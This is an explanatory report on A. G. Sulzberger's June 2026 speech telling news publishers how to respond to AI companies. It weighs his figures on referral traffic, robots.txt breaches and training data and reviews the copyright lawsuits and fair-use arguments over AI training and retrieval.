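# Sulzberger's June 2026 playbook for how news publishers should respond to AI companies

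## What did Sulzberger tell publishers to do?

On 1 June 2026, A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, opened the World News Media Congress in Marseille with a speech titled "AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square". He accused AI companies of stealing journalism on an unprecedented scale and told the news executives attending that their profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" in response. He gave them eight pieces of advice, four on defending their work against AI companies and four on strengthening their own organisations. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, republished the full text.

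The congress is the annual meeting of the World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA), which represents about 3,000 news publishing companies and technology entrepreneurs. Its 77th edition brought more than 1,300 delegates to the Palais du Pharo, the largest turnout in the association's history according to The Media Leader's *New York Times publisher warns journalism faces its 'Napster moment'*. The delegates came from 60 countries according to The Media Leader, or 65 according to Media Rights Agenda's *WAN-IFRA to Host 78th World News Media Congress in Stockholm* (2026). Many of the delegates Sulzberger addressed run news organisations, where they sign licensing contracts and decide whether to hire lawyers. They applauded loudly, according to the AFP report in New Vision, *New York Times publisher slams AI companies' 'brazen theft' from news outlets* (2026).

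Sulzberger has been publisher of the Times since 2018 and chairman of its parent company since 2021. He oversees the newsroom and the business, according to *A.G. Sulzberger*, a profile from the online journalism conference ISOJ. His family bought the paper in 1896, and he is the sixth family member to run it, according to Public Radio Tulsa's (2017) report on the announcement of his appointment.

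### How AI products use news

Most of what Sulzberger said depends on the distinction between training, which happens while a company builds an AI model, and retrieval, which happens each time the finished product looks up outside material to answer a question.

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a very large mathematical function. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights, which start out random. In training, software feeds the model a text and has it assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which the adjustment makes "people" more likely after "There are few". Repeating this over an enormous collection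 of texts produces a general statistical model of language. The weights mostly hold patterns, but they can also hold some memorised text. The Office cited research in which one model had memorised at least 1% of its training set of more than 200 million documents.

A model's training stops at some date, so it needs retrieval to answer questions about later news. The Copyright Office gives the example of a user asking which show won the Outstanding Drama award at the 2024 Emmys. Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, generates a few search queries, and the surrounding system sends them to a search engine. The system then retrieves the full text of the top results, including articles from CBS and Billboard, and adds it to the model's input. The model uses that text to write its answer, and the user may never open the CBS page. A new question can repeat the process, which is why Sulzberger said the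 taking continues after training, "countless times every single day."

Both uses require copies of web pages. AI companies get many of these copies by scraping, in which programs called bots or crawlers copy pages automatically. Search engines also use crawlers. Some AI developers run their own crawlers, and many use Common Crawl, a free repository that the Copyright Office described as holding more than 250 billion pages collected over 17 years.

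A publisher can ask a crawler to stay out through robots.txt, a small text file at the top level of a website. The file lists crawlers by name, with the parts of the site each may or may not visit. A line naming "ExampleBot", followed by a "disallow" line for the archive, tells the operator of ExampleBot that the archive is off limits. The engineer Martijn Koster devised the system in 1994, and it is now a published internet standard. But a crawler can ignore the file and still get the page. Koster, Illyes and colleagues wrote in *Robots Exclusion Protocol* that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules and that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". To control access, they recommend a security measure such as a login.

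A licensing deal is a contract under which an AI company pays to use a publisher's work for training, retrieval or both. The Copyright Office noted that developers also benefit, because licensed material is reliably good and competitors may not have it. Some publishers have instead accepted pay-per-use, a small payment each time an AI system scrapes or uses an article. Sulzberger calls these micropayments.

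### The case against the companies

Sulzberger began his case by saying that an AI model needs talent, computing, energy and data. AI companies pay for chips, data centres and electricity, he said, and they offer the most sought-after engineers packages running to hundreds of millions of dollars, but they take the data without asking. He argued that no chief executive would consider stealing chips from an Nvidia factory or illegally tapping a power line. He disliked the word "data" because he thought it makes books, films, music and journalism sound like a bulk commodity, and he suggested "copyrighted content" as more accurate.

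Sulzberger argued that lack of money does not explain the difference. He put the combined valuation of the six leading AI companies at $11 trillion and private AI investment in the United States at nearly $350 billion in 2025. He estimated that less than half of 1% of that investment goes to the people and companies whose work supplies the data. Because the contracts are private, he based this estimate on deals reported in the press. He compared these figures with the cost of journalism, noting that the Times alone spent more than $2 billion in 2025 to publish nearly half a million articles, photos, videos and podcasts.

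Sulzberger went through the reasons AI companies give for rejecting the charge of theft. They say that innovation requires the material, that they take only facts, which nobody can own, and that deals are slow and expensive. They also rely on fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Sometimes they add that a duty to pay would make America lose the AI race to China.

Sulzberger replied that a chatbot can supply the facts only because its maker copied entire articles, including their wording and style. He said that hiring lawyers to draft licences is cheaper and quicker than building data centres and power plants, and that fair use does not cover copying that produces a substitute for the original. He also argued that America weakens itself against China if it abandons the intellectual property protection behind its creative industries.

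Sulzberger's most important reply is the one on fair use, but he asserted it more than he argued it. He also answered a weaker form of the companies' practical objection. The Copyright Office recorded a stronger one, a warning that the most advanced systems need so much material, of so many kinds, that licensing all of it is not practically possible. His point about the price of lawyers does not settle that objection.

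Sulzberger then described how AI companies' taking of news content affects publishers' income. For years search engines and social platforms took a growing share of the advertising money that had gone to news organisations, but they sent readers back through links. Publishers earned money from these visits, known as referral traffic, by showing ads or selling subscriptions. An AI answer assembled from news articles gives readers less reason to click. Sulzberger cited industry research that getting a Google user to click a link is ten times harder than it was a decade ago, and a study in which competing AI models sent referral traffic at a rate 96% below that of Google search. He added that the largest newspapers tracked by the measurement firm Comscore had lost more than 45% of their traffic on average over four years. He doubted that licensing fees or micropayments would make up the loss,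 and said that many smaller publishers had received no offer.

Less revenue means fewer reporters. Sulzberger argued that AI products can draw on the public record but struggle to add to it, so people still have to go out and find witnesses and documents. American newsrooms were shrinking long before ChatGPT. By the estimates he used, the country lost 75% of its journalists and more than 3,000 newspapers in two decades. If AI speeds up the decline, the public loses the reporting, and AI companies lose the new facts their products depend on. He called this a possible "tragedy of the civic commons", after the parable in which each herder gains by adding another animal to a shared pasture until nothing grows there. He said he would welcome technology companies competing with publishers by sending out their own reporters.

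### The eight steps

The first four steps, the defence steps, concern a publisher's dealings with AI companies and with the people who regulate them:

1. Stand up for your rights. Publishers should insist that AI companies respect their intellectual property and push back when they do not. This takes courage and sometimes money, he granted, but a publisher that quietly tolerates the taking will in the end be unable to carry on its work.
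2. Deal carefully. Selling a licence is reasonable, but a publisher should think about the long-term viability of the deal. Before accepting, it should ask whether the payment comes close to fair value and whether it keeps a meaningful say over how the AI company uses the work.
3. Push your legislators. The industry should agree on a short list of demands, and he proposed four: reinforce intellectual property protection; make bots identify themselves and limit their scraping without permission; require transparency about when and how AI companies use news; and make those companies legally responsible for defamatory content that they generate.
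4. Join together. News publishers should work with one another and with other creative industries, through trade associations and amicus briefs (arguments that outsiders to a court case submit to the judge). They should also study how the music business survived Napster, the file-sharing service that spread pirated songs.

The other four, the resilience steps, concern the publisher's own organisation:

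5. Use AI the right way. Newsrooms should write thoughtful standards for responsible use, and then be "aggressive and creative" in applying the technology to their journalism and their business.
6. Be a destination first. Publishers will still meet new readers on technology platforms, but they should teach those readers that it is better to come to the publisher directly.
7. Focus on original reporting. Publishers should stop chasing search and social algorithms with clickbait, aggregation and hot takes, and invest in journalism distinctive enough to draw people in by itself.
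8. Explain why journalism matters. The industry should make the public case that healthy societies and strong democracies need original reporting, and show how the technology companies' actions endanger it.

The defence steps address AI companies' taking of publishers' content. The resilience steps prepare publishers for AI companies coming between them and their readers, whatever courts or legislatures do. Sulzberger seemed to expect a good deal of that, telling the delegates that the technology giants have already taken their content and intend to use it regardless.

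Sulzberger described his list as "a few ideas" and said he was confident that "more and better ideas" would emerge from the people in the room. So for most of the steps, he named an aim and left the method to the publisher. He introduced even the demands for legislators, the most specific part of the list, as "starter ideas". "Playbook" is a convenient label rather than his own term, much like the "8-point plan" in The Audiencers' *Inside WAN-IFRA Marseille 2026* (2026), a recap by a team that attended the congress.

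### His limits on the argument, and his interest in it

Sulzberger told publishers to use AI aggressively, in the same speech that accused AI companies of theft. He expected some technology leaders to portray the speech as anti-AI, and he conceded that established businesses, such as a 175-year-old newspaper, have a tradition of complaining about new technology. But he said he fully believed that AI could do a great deal of good. His colleagues at the Times already use it to report, edit, distribute and sell their journalism, with humans making the decisions. He objects to choices made by the companies that control the technology, because he thinks those choices break settled law and threaten the viability of creative work. In a July interview with *Wired*, recounted by Schuler (2026) in *Journalismus in den USA*, he likewise said that AI is a tool for the Times and must not replace journalism.

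Sulzberger's company has a financial stake in the dispute. The Times is suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and it later sued Perplexity, which makes an AI search product. *New York Times chief* (Tobitt, 2026) reported the day after the speech that the Times had spent more than $20 million on these cases by the time he spoke, and that it also licenses its work to Amazon. Sulzberger discussed the lawsuits and their cost in the speech, and he named the Times among the publishers that have signed licensing deals.

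The New York Times Company has since continued this approach. In September, its chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, said that AI companies using Times journalism "have to pay us" and that the Times would enforce its rights (Katz, 2026, *New York Times CEO Warns AI Companies*). By October, the Times had joined SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights), a coalition of publishers that wants common standards for AI licensing (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

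The Times stands to gain if other publishers follow Sulzberger's advice. Every publisher that refuses a cheap deal makes it a little harder for an AI company to call the Times's price unreasonable, and a stronger copyright law would protect the paper's archive, which he put at 20 million works. The Times's interest doesn't make his advice wrong, and publishers with much smaller archives would benefit from the same law. But most of them cannot spend $20 million on lawyers, as he acknowledged, and many have no offers from AI companies to consider.

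## Are his facts about AI and news right?

Sulzberger's figures mostly point in the right direction, but several measure something narrower or older than he told the delegates. He named few of the studies behind them. Much of the data on traffic and scraping comes from companies that sell publishers products meant to address these problems.

### Clicks from Google and from chatbots

The claim that a Google click is ten times harder to get than a decade ago probably comes from Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for more than a fifth of domains. Prince wrote in Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025) that it had become almost ten times harder for a website to get the same traffic from Google. He had a product to promote, since the post announced that Cloudflare would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid.

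Prince explained the calculation in City AM's *The man on a mission to save the internet*. Ten years ago Google sent a site one visitor for every two pages it scraped, and now it sends one for every 19. That ratio gets worse when Google sends fewer visitors, but also when its crawler copies more pages.

Google has sent sites fewer visitors and crawled them more, according to the mid-2025 edition of TollBit's *State of the Bots*, a regular report from a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access. Visits from Google to a fixed group of sites fell by about 9% between July 2024 and June 2025. Over roughly the same year, TollBit's count of visits per 100 Google crawls fell by 31%, from 454 to 312. Google had increased its crawling by about a third after expanding AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries it places above its links. A ratio of crawls to visits can therefore make the loss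 of readers look much larger than it is.

The share of searches that end without a click is a more direct test of Sulzberger's claim. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) put it at about 45% in 2016 and 68% in the first four months of 2026, using panels of people who let a firm record their browsing. The share of searches that led to a click fell from about 55% to 32%, which makes a click about 1.7 times harder to get. The two figures come from different panels, and SparkToro's co-founder Rand Fishkin called comparing them "a bit of apples and oranges".

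These clicks include those on advertisements and on Google's own services, such as YouTube. Clicks to the rest of the web fell faster, from 360 per 1,000 American searches in 2024 to 232 in 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows*. That loss of more than a third is serious for publishers, but nowhere near tenfold. SparkToro has an interest in the subject, since it sells audience research software and Fishkin is publishing a book on marketing without clicks.

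Sulzberger's figure for chatbots, a 96% gap in referrals, is better. It matches the first edition of TollBit's *State of the Bots*, which covers the last quarter of 2024. TollBit divided the number of visits arriving from chatbots by the number of times their bots had fetched a page to answer a question, and got 0.33%. That is 96% lower than 8.63%, the average click rate it used for Google's top ten search results.

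The two rates count different things, since the chatbot rate is based on pages that bots fetch and the Google rate on links that searchers see. The Google rate also looks too high. If each of ten results drew 8.63% of searchers, 100 searches would produce 86 clicks, but SparkToro's 2024 data showed only 36 clicks to the open web per 100 searches. Even with that lower number, the chatbot rate is roughly 90% below Google's. TollBit described its chatbot rate as a maximum because some bots disguise themselves and it can't count the pages they fetch.

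The figure was 18 months old when Sulzberger used it, but later data supported it. Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren't slowing web scraping* reported TollBit's data for the end of 2025, which showed that the click rate from AI tools had dropped to 0.27%, from 0.8% two quarters earlier. Google was sending sites 678 human visitors for every one from an AI application. Sites with AI licensing deals did better, but their click rate also fell, from 8.8% in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.33% in the last.

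Chartbeat, a source outside the scraping business, runs analytics software on thousands of publishers' sites. According to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), Chartbeat's data showed that page views from ChatGPT referrals grew by more than 200% in 2025, but chatbots still supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views.

### How much of the lost traffic is AI's doing?

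Sulzberger said that the shift to AI answers had "of course" led news traffic to plummet, citing Comscore's figure of a 45% decline. That figure covers visits to the largest newspapers from all sources over four years. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, about halfway through that period.

The timing of traffic declines in other data is hard to explain by AI alone. Zhao and Berman's *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found a drop in publishers' traffic after early 2023. After May 2024, visits from search fell, but so did direct visits, which people make by typing an address or using a bookmark. Summaries on Google's results page can't easily explain the fall in direct visits. Google also made a major change to its ranking algorithm in August 2024, which could have changed search traffic by itself.

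Social platforms also contributed. AdExchanger reported that the head of the music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews most for its losses, but said Facebook and X had also hurt the site by making links less prominent.

The recent fall in visits from Google is easier to measure. They fell by a third across more than 2,500 sites between November 2024 and November 2025, according to Chartbeat data published by the Reuters Institute. Axios reported almost the same result from Chartbeat for December to December. Page views from Google Search fell 34% and those from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, fell 15%, with small publishers losing the most.

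Earlier measurements showed smaller losses. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers by the trade body Digital Content Next, in which the median publisher's Google referrals over eight weeks in mid-2025 were 10% lower than a year earlier. TollBit's 9% figure is from about the same time. The losses may have accelerated in the second half of 2025, or Chartbeat's clients may differ from the sites in the other two samples.

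The cleanest test of AI's effect on clicks is an experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which involved about 1,000 people over two weeks. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without a click by 33%, and users reported no greater satisfaction. The experiment assigned people at random, which matters because people who see a summary would otherwise probably be asking different questions from people who don't.

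A widely cited Pew Research Center study followed almost 70,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Some of that gap would probably exist even without the summaries, since they tend to appear on questions with short answers.

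Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), studied Wikipedia, where the same article often exists in several languages. Google introduced AI Overviews in different places at different times, so they compared how search traffic to each English article and to its German or French version changed from before to after. If both versions would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between those changes is the effect of the summaries. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) puts the estimated loss at about 15% of daily traffic for the exposed articles. Wikipedia is a poor proxy for a newspaper, though, because its readers often want one settled fact, which is what a summary supplies best.

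A rough calculation suggests that AI Overviews don't account for all of the one-third fall. SparkToro cites data from the search-marketing firm Ahrefs showing that AI Overviews appear on a little over 20% of searches, and that click rates are nearly 60% lower when they do. If those searches would otherwise have drawn clicks at the average rate, AI Overviews remove about 12% of all clicks. Some of those clicks had already been lost by November 2024, when the Chartbeat comparison begins.

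AI Overviews are also comparatively rare on news searches, which is one of Google's standard replies to publishers. But a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, cited in UCLA Anderson Review, found that click-through rates fell 41% in a year even on searches without an AI Overview, and nobody has established why.

Chatbots may explain some of the rest, because people who ask ChatGPT a question don't need to search for the answer. Padilla, Lam and colleagues followed 2,041 Americans who began using chatbots in 2022 and 2023. Their searching didn't change for about five months, then fell by 21.7%. They still used Google to find particular websites but typed fewer questions into it.

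The loss fell almost entirely on small sites. Traffic to the 500 most visited websites showed no significant decline, while traffic to the 4.5 million or so smallest fell by 41.8%. The biggest newspapers, the ones in Sulzberger's Comscore figure, are more like the most visited sites. The study covers only the first generation of chatbots, so it offers little evidence about how people have used the much better ones since.

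Google disputes that there is a general decline. Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable". She has also argued that AI Overviews mostly remove visits in which someone grabs a fact and leaves. Google has published no data for either claim. Search Engine Journal pointed out that total clicks could hold steady while clicks per search fall, if people search more. Even if Reid is right about the total, the Chartbeat figures mean that a smaller share of it is reaching news publishers.

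AI has probably caused a substantial part of the drop in publishers' traffic from Google since 2024. But the 45% figure also includes changes in social media traffic, fewer direct visits and any changes in 2022 and 2023, so it doesn't measure the damage AI has done.

### Breaches of robots.txt

Sulzberger told the delegates that about 30% of AI bot scrapes violate explicit restrictions, "including content protected behind paywalls". The figure comes from TollBit and covers the last quarter of 2025. Digiday describes it as the share of scrapes that went against a site's robots.txt file.

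That supports the first half of his sentence better than the second. Robots.txt can cover free pages as well as paid ones, so a bot that ignores it has not necessarily got past a paywall. TollBit has a separate tool, the Scraper Audit, that lets publishers test whether particular scrapers can extract a paywalled article (TollBit, 2026). Sulzberger also compared the taking to theft from a locked house, but that comparison fits robots.txt poorly because the file lists a publisher's rules without blocking bots that ignore them.

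TollBit's rate rose from 3.3% at the end of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025, and later reached 30%. A few breaches may be accidental, since a crawler can take one to three days to register a change in the file. The rate may also miss some breaches, because TollBit can only attribute visits to bots that identify themselves. In its first report, TollBit estimated that unidentified scrapers were visiting sites almost as often as the declared AI bots.

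OpenAI's documentation says robots.txt may not apply to its bot ChatGPT-User because a person starts each request, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reported. The bot fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question. Perplexity takes the same position on its own fetching bot, while Anthropic says all three of its bots follow robots.txt. TollBit counts every request for a page that robots.txt forbids as a bypass, whatever the company's policy.

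The argument has some force, because an ordinary web browser doesn't check robots.txt either. But a browser brings the publisher a reader who may earn it some money, and a fetching bot doesn't. The timing also weakens OpenAI's case. TollBit found that 42% of ChatGPT-User's scrapes in the final quarter of 2025 were of sites that had disallowed the bot. OpenAI's old wording about the bot's compliance was in place for most of that quarter, since the company removed it on 9 December, according to PPC Land (2026).

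In TollBit's report on the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified page fetchers in Europe reached forbidden pages. This lower figure covers only one continent and one type of bot, so it doesn't show that breaches have halved. European publishers also set fewer restrictions on bots, with only 9% of sites disallowing Anthropic's fetching bot, compared with 26% in North America. All of these figures describe TollBit's customers, nearly 4,000 publishers in the 2026 report, and the media researcher Grzegorz Piechota cautioned in Digiday that the mix of customers may affect the results.

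The evidence supports Sulzberger's claim that AI companies keep taking publishers' content long after training. On national news sites, TollBit counted almost five retrieval scrapes for every training scrape in the second quarter of 2025. But Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* reported that training accounted for nearly 80% of AI bot activity across the web as a whole. The difference makes sense because news dates quickly. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reported that sites in TollBit's data went from one AI bot visit per 200 human visits at the start of 2025 to one per 31 at the end.

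Zhao and Berman found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The loss appeared in data on human browsing, so it wasn't only a drop in bot visits. Most of the publishers blocked the crawlers in 2023, before AI Overviews launched, so the effect could be larger or smaller now.

### News sites in the training data

Sulzberger also said five of the top ten sites used to train some of the most popular language models belong to news publishers. This matches an April 2023 analysis by The Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI. They ranked the websites in C4, a filtered collection of pages that Common Crawl gathered in 2019. The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, The Guardian, Forbes and HuffPost were in the top ten.

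Google trained its T5 model on C4, and Meta used it for the first version of LLaMA, so the claim was true of well-known models. It is less informative about the products people use in 2026, because their makers mostly keep their training data secret. The Times ranked fourth among the roughly 15 million websites in C4, but supplied less than a tenth of 1% of the text. The ranking is good evidence that AI developers copied a lot of journalism, but not of how much a model's quality depends on any one newspaper.

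### Errors, credit and AI-written pages

Sulzberger's claim about accuracy comes from a study that the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published with the BBC in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions, graded about 3,000 answers, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

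Sulzberger described this as assistants having "significantly misrepresented the news in nearly half of all answers". The broadcasters used similar language when they announced the results, but the wording suggests more falsehood than they found. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. An answer could have both kinds of problem, and one with correct facts but a bad citation still counted toward the 45%.

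Even without the 45% figure, one seriously inaccurate answer in five is a bad result. The graders worked for organisations with a stake in how AI products treat news, though journalists are well suited to comparing an answer with the original reporting. The bigger weakness is that the answers date from mid-2025, and AI companies have replaced the models behind them several times since. Google says it displays an AI Overview only where its systems have "high confidence in the quality of the responses". The 45% describes how four products performed in 2025, not the error rate of AI in late 2026.

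Sulzberger said that OpenAI credited the news organisations behind its information in just 1% of responses, citing "one study" that he didn't name. The result depends heavily on how the study was set up. A model that answers without retrieving any articles will rarely name one, while a model that has just retrieved five could link to all of them. The result also depends on whether a link counts as credit or the answer has to name the newspaper in its text. Without those details, the 1% figure can't support a general statement about ChatGPT.

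Sulzberger's weakest figure is an estimate he attributed to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, that AI already generates a majority of online content. It probably comes from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, a 2024 paper by Brian Thompson and colleagues, some of them researchers at Amazon. They studied a collection of sentences that exist online in more than one language. About 57% of those sentences appeared in three or more languages, and the poor quality of many suggested that software had translated them.

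Several news outlets turned this into a claim that AI had written 57% of the internet. But the researchers started with text that people or machines had already translated, which leaves out every page that exists in only one language. Machine translation is also different from writing an article with a chatbot, and it was common on the web long before ChatGPT. The paper is good evidence that machine translations fill much of the web in less widely spoken languages, but it doesn't support what Sulzberger said.

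### Which figures a publisher can safely repeat

In step three of his list, Sulzberger tells publishers to go to their legislators, and AI companies' lobbyists will check the numbers they use there. The 96% gap in referrals is solid enough to use, and so is the 30% if the publisher says that it refers to robots.txt. The training-data ranking and the broadcasters' 45% should be given with their dates. The tenfold drop in clicks and the Comscore figure stretch the evidence, and the one-third fall in Google traffic reported by Chartbeat supports the same point and is harder to dispute. Publishers would need a named study before relying on the 1%, and they should drop the Amazon claim.

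## Can publishers enforce their rights against AI companies?

Sulzberger's first step is "Stand up for your rights". The main right is copyright, which forbids copying an article without permission unless an exception such as fair use applies. Publishers can defend it by blocking AI companies' bots, which is cheap and limits future copying, though some bots still get through. They can also sue, which is slow and expensive but can bring in money for past copying. In the United States, publishers have a better case against AI answers than against the use of articles for training.

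### Blocking bots

A robots.txt file only asks bots to stay away, so a publisher that wants to block them has to make its server refuse to send the page. The server can check the name each program gives when it requests a page and refuse those on a list. This stops bots that give their real names, but not a bot that identifies itself as Chrome. Blocking services such as Cloudflare therefore also check the IP address behind each request and look for behaviour that no reader shows, such as opening 300 articles in a minute.

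Many news sites with paywalls send the whole article to the browser and then cover it with a subscription box, which a bot can ignore. If the server instead withholds the text until someone logs in, the bot needs an account.

Even a perfect block doesn't affect articles that AI companies have already copied. Those articles stay in training sets and in public collections such as Common Crawl, and a publisher can't remove them from a trained model.

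Articles can also reach AI companies through intermediaries. Reddit is suing SerpApi, accusing it of scraping Reddit's content to sell to Perplexity. A Manhattan judge let most of that case go ahead in July 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. In the autumn, the Times, the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel sued Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, accusing it of bypassing paywalls and selling scraped articles to AI firms, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*. If they are right, a publisher could block every AI company and still find its articles in AI products.

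Google is a harder problem because it uses the same crawler for its search results and for AI Overviews, so a publisher that blocks the crawler also drops out of search. Even blocking only the AI crawlers may reduce a publisher's traffic, given the 7% loss that Zhao and Berman found.

A real barrier can also help in court. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids breaking through a technical lock on a copyrighted work. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who is also hearing the Times's case against OpenAI, held that robots.txt is not such a lock, and compared it to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. A publisher whose server requires a login has a better chance of bringing this extra claim. A line in robots.txt is still useful evidence that the AI company knew the publisher objected. TollBit found that about 30% of scrapes ignored the file, which suggests such evidence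 is plentiful.

### What the Times accuses the companies of

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in Manhattan in December 2023. It objected separately to training, to what the models produce, and to retrieval.

The Times said the companies had copied millions of its articles to train their models. As evidence about outputs, it filed 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles almost word for word. Its complaint about retrieval included product reviews from Wirecutter, a Times site that earns a commission when readers follow its links to a shop. Microsoft's chatbot had repeated Wirecutter's recommendations without those links, so the Times lost both the visit and the commission.

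*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft say training is fair use because the models "learn" from the works and don't reproduce them. OpenAI dismissed the 100 examples as the product of a rare bug. It said the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get them and had pasted parts of its own articles into the prompts. That is a reasonable point about how often ordinary users see copied text, but it doesn't explain how the model could continue the articles unless it had stored them in some form.

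The two sides have therefore fought over ChatGPT's conversation logs, the best evidence of what real users receive. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. In July the news organisations asked for sanctions. They accused OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If a judge finds that a company destroyed evidence on purpose, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence would have hurt the company.

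The news plaintiffs now assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. US law sets minimum damages of $750 per infringed work if the owner registered the copyright in time, which would total about $8 billion for all 10.8 million. OpenAI can argue for far less, because the law treats a compilation as one work and a day's newspaper may count as a compilation. Rijo notes that OpenAI lists two orders from 2026 that narrowed the claims against it.

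The Times sued Perplexity in December 2025, mostly over retrieval. The Times says Perplexity copies its articles, including paywalled ones, produces answers that can replace them, and sometimes attributes invented statements to the paper. In a similar suit by CNN, Perplexity argues that it can't be liable for the automated responses its "answer engine" gives to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. That argument is stronger for text that a user deliberately extracts than for the fetching of news pages, which Perplexity designed its product to do.

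By June 2026 these cases had cost the Times more than $20 million over two and a half years, about 1% of what it spent on journalism in 2025. The same amount would cover four years of a local paper's $5 million newsroom budget. Kopit Levien, the Times's chief executive, said in June that she believed the law was on the paper's side, according to Axios' *NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity* (2026). When Axios asked about the plan if the Times loses, she pointed to the company's work to build "resilience".

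### Fair use when a company trains a model

Courts weigh four factors when deciding whether copying is fair use, according to the law firm Reed Smith: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. No single factor decides the case.

Suppose a local newspaper spends three months establishing that its county skipped safety inspections on 14 bridges, then publishes a 1,500-word article about it. An AI company copies the article and trains a model on it.

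When courts weigh the purpose of a use, they ask whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work and doesn't just take its place. AI companies say that nobody reads the article during training, and that software uses it to adjust a model that will go on to translate letters and write code. A tech trade group argued in a brief quoted by Rijo that the works "are not copied to be consumed or distributed". Publishers reply that the finished model also answers questions about current affairs, as a newspaper does. The purposes overlap for only a small part of what the model can do, so the AI company probably wins this factor.

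The nature of the work also helps the AI company. Copyright protects the newspaper's wording but not the fact that the county skipped the inspections, and courts give factual writing less protection than fiction. Judges rarely decide a case on this basis.

On the amount used, the company copied all 1,500 words of the article. It can argue that a model learns little from fragments, and that courts give more weight to how much of the work reaches the public. This defence depends on the model not reproducing the article later, so it is weakened by memorisation and by every example of copied output that the publishers can find.

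The effect on the market is the hardest factor to predict. The newspaper could claim it lost a licence fee. AI companies call this circular, since anyone who copies without paying has avoided a fee, and the two judges who ruled on language models in 2025 agreed. But the appeals court that covers New York held in 1994, in a case about photocopied journal articles, that lost fees count when a market for licences exists or is likely to develop. Stein has to follow that court, and AI companies have been signing licences with news publishers for several years.

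The newspaper could also claim "market dilution", the theory that a model harms writers by flooding the market with competing works, even if none of them copies anyone's text. This theory suits romance novelists better than reporters, because a model trained last year can't produce a story about what the county does next week.

### Fair use when a chatbot answers from an article

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot which bridges the county failed to inspect. The chatbot fetches the article and writes three paragraphs based on it, and the resident never visits the newspaper's site.

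The chatbot and the newspaper now have nearly the same purpose, to tell a resident about the bridges. AI companies compare retrieval to a search engine, which courts have allowed to copy pages so that people can find them, and they add that an answer can combine several sources and link to each. But a search engine sends people to the page. The Copyright Office sided with publishers on this point in 2025, writing that retrieval is less likely to be transformative if the product summarises news articles. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side in the OpenAI case, told Stein that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not, Rijo reported.

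A 2013 ruling from the same Manhattan court also helps publishers. Meltwater, a monitoring service, scraped Associated Press stories and sent excerpts to paying customers, who rarely clicked through to the originals. Meltwater described itself as a search engine, but the judge held that it was a substitute for the news and that its copying was not fair use.

The AI company's best reply is that the article is factual and copyright doesn't protect facts. If the chatbot lists the 14 bridges in its own words, it takes only facts and its answer doesn't infringe. The newspaper has no claim over that list, even though it spent three months on the story and the list is what its readers most wanted. It could still object to the copy of the article that the system made to write the answer, but a court may see less harm in a copy that no reader saw.

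Two sentences of fact in an AI answer are probably safe, but six paragraphs that follow an article's structure and phrasing are not. In November 2025 another Manhattan judge, Colleen McMahon, refused to dismiss news publishers' claim against the AI company Cohere over summaries that did not copy whole articles. She found that the publishers had plausibly alleged that some summaries tracked the originals' organisation and style too closely.

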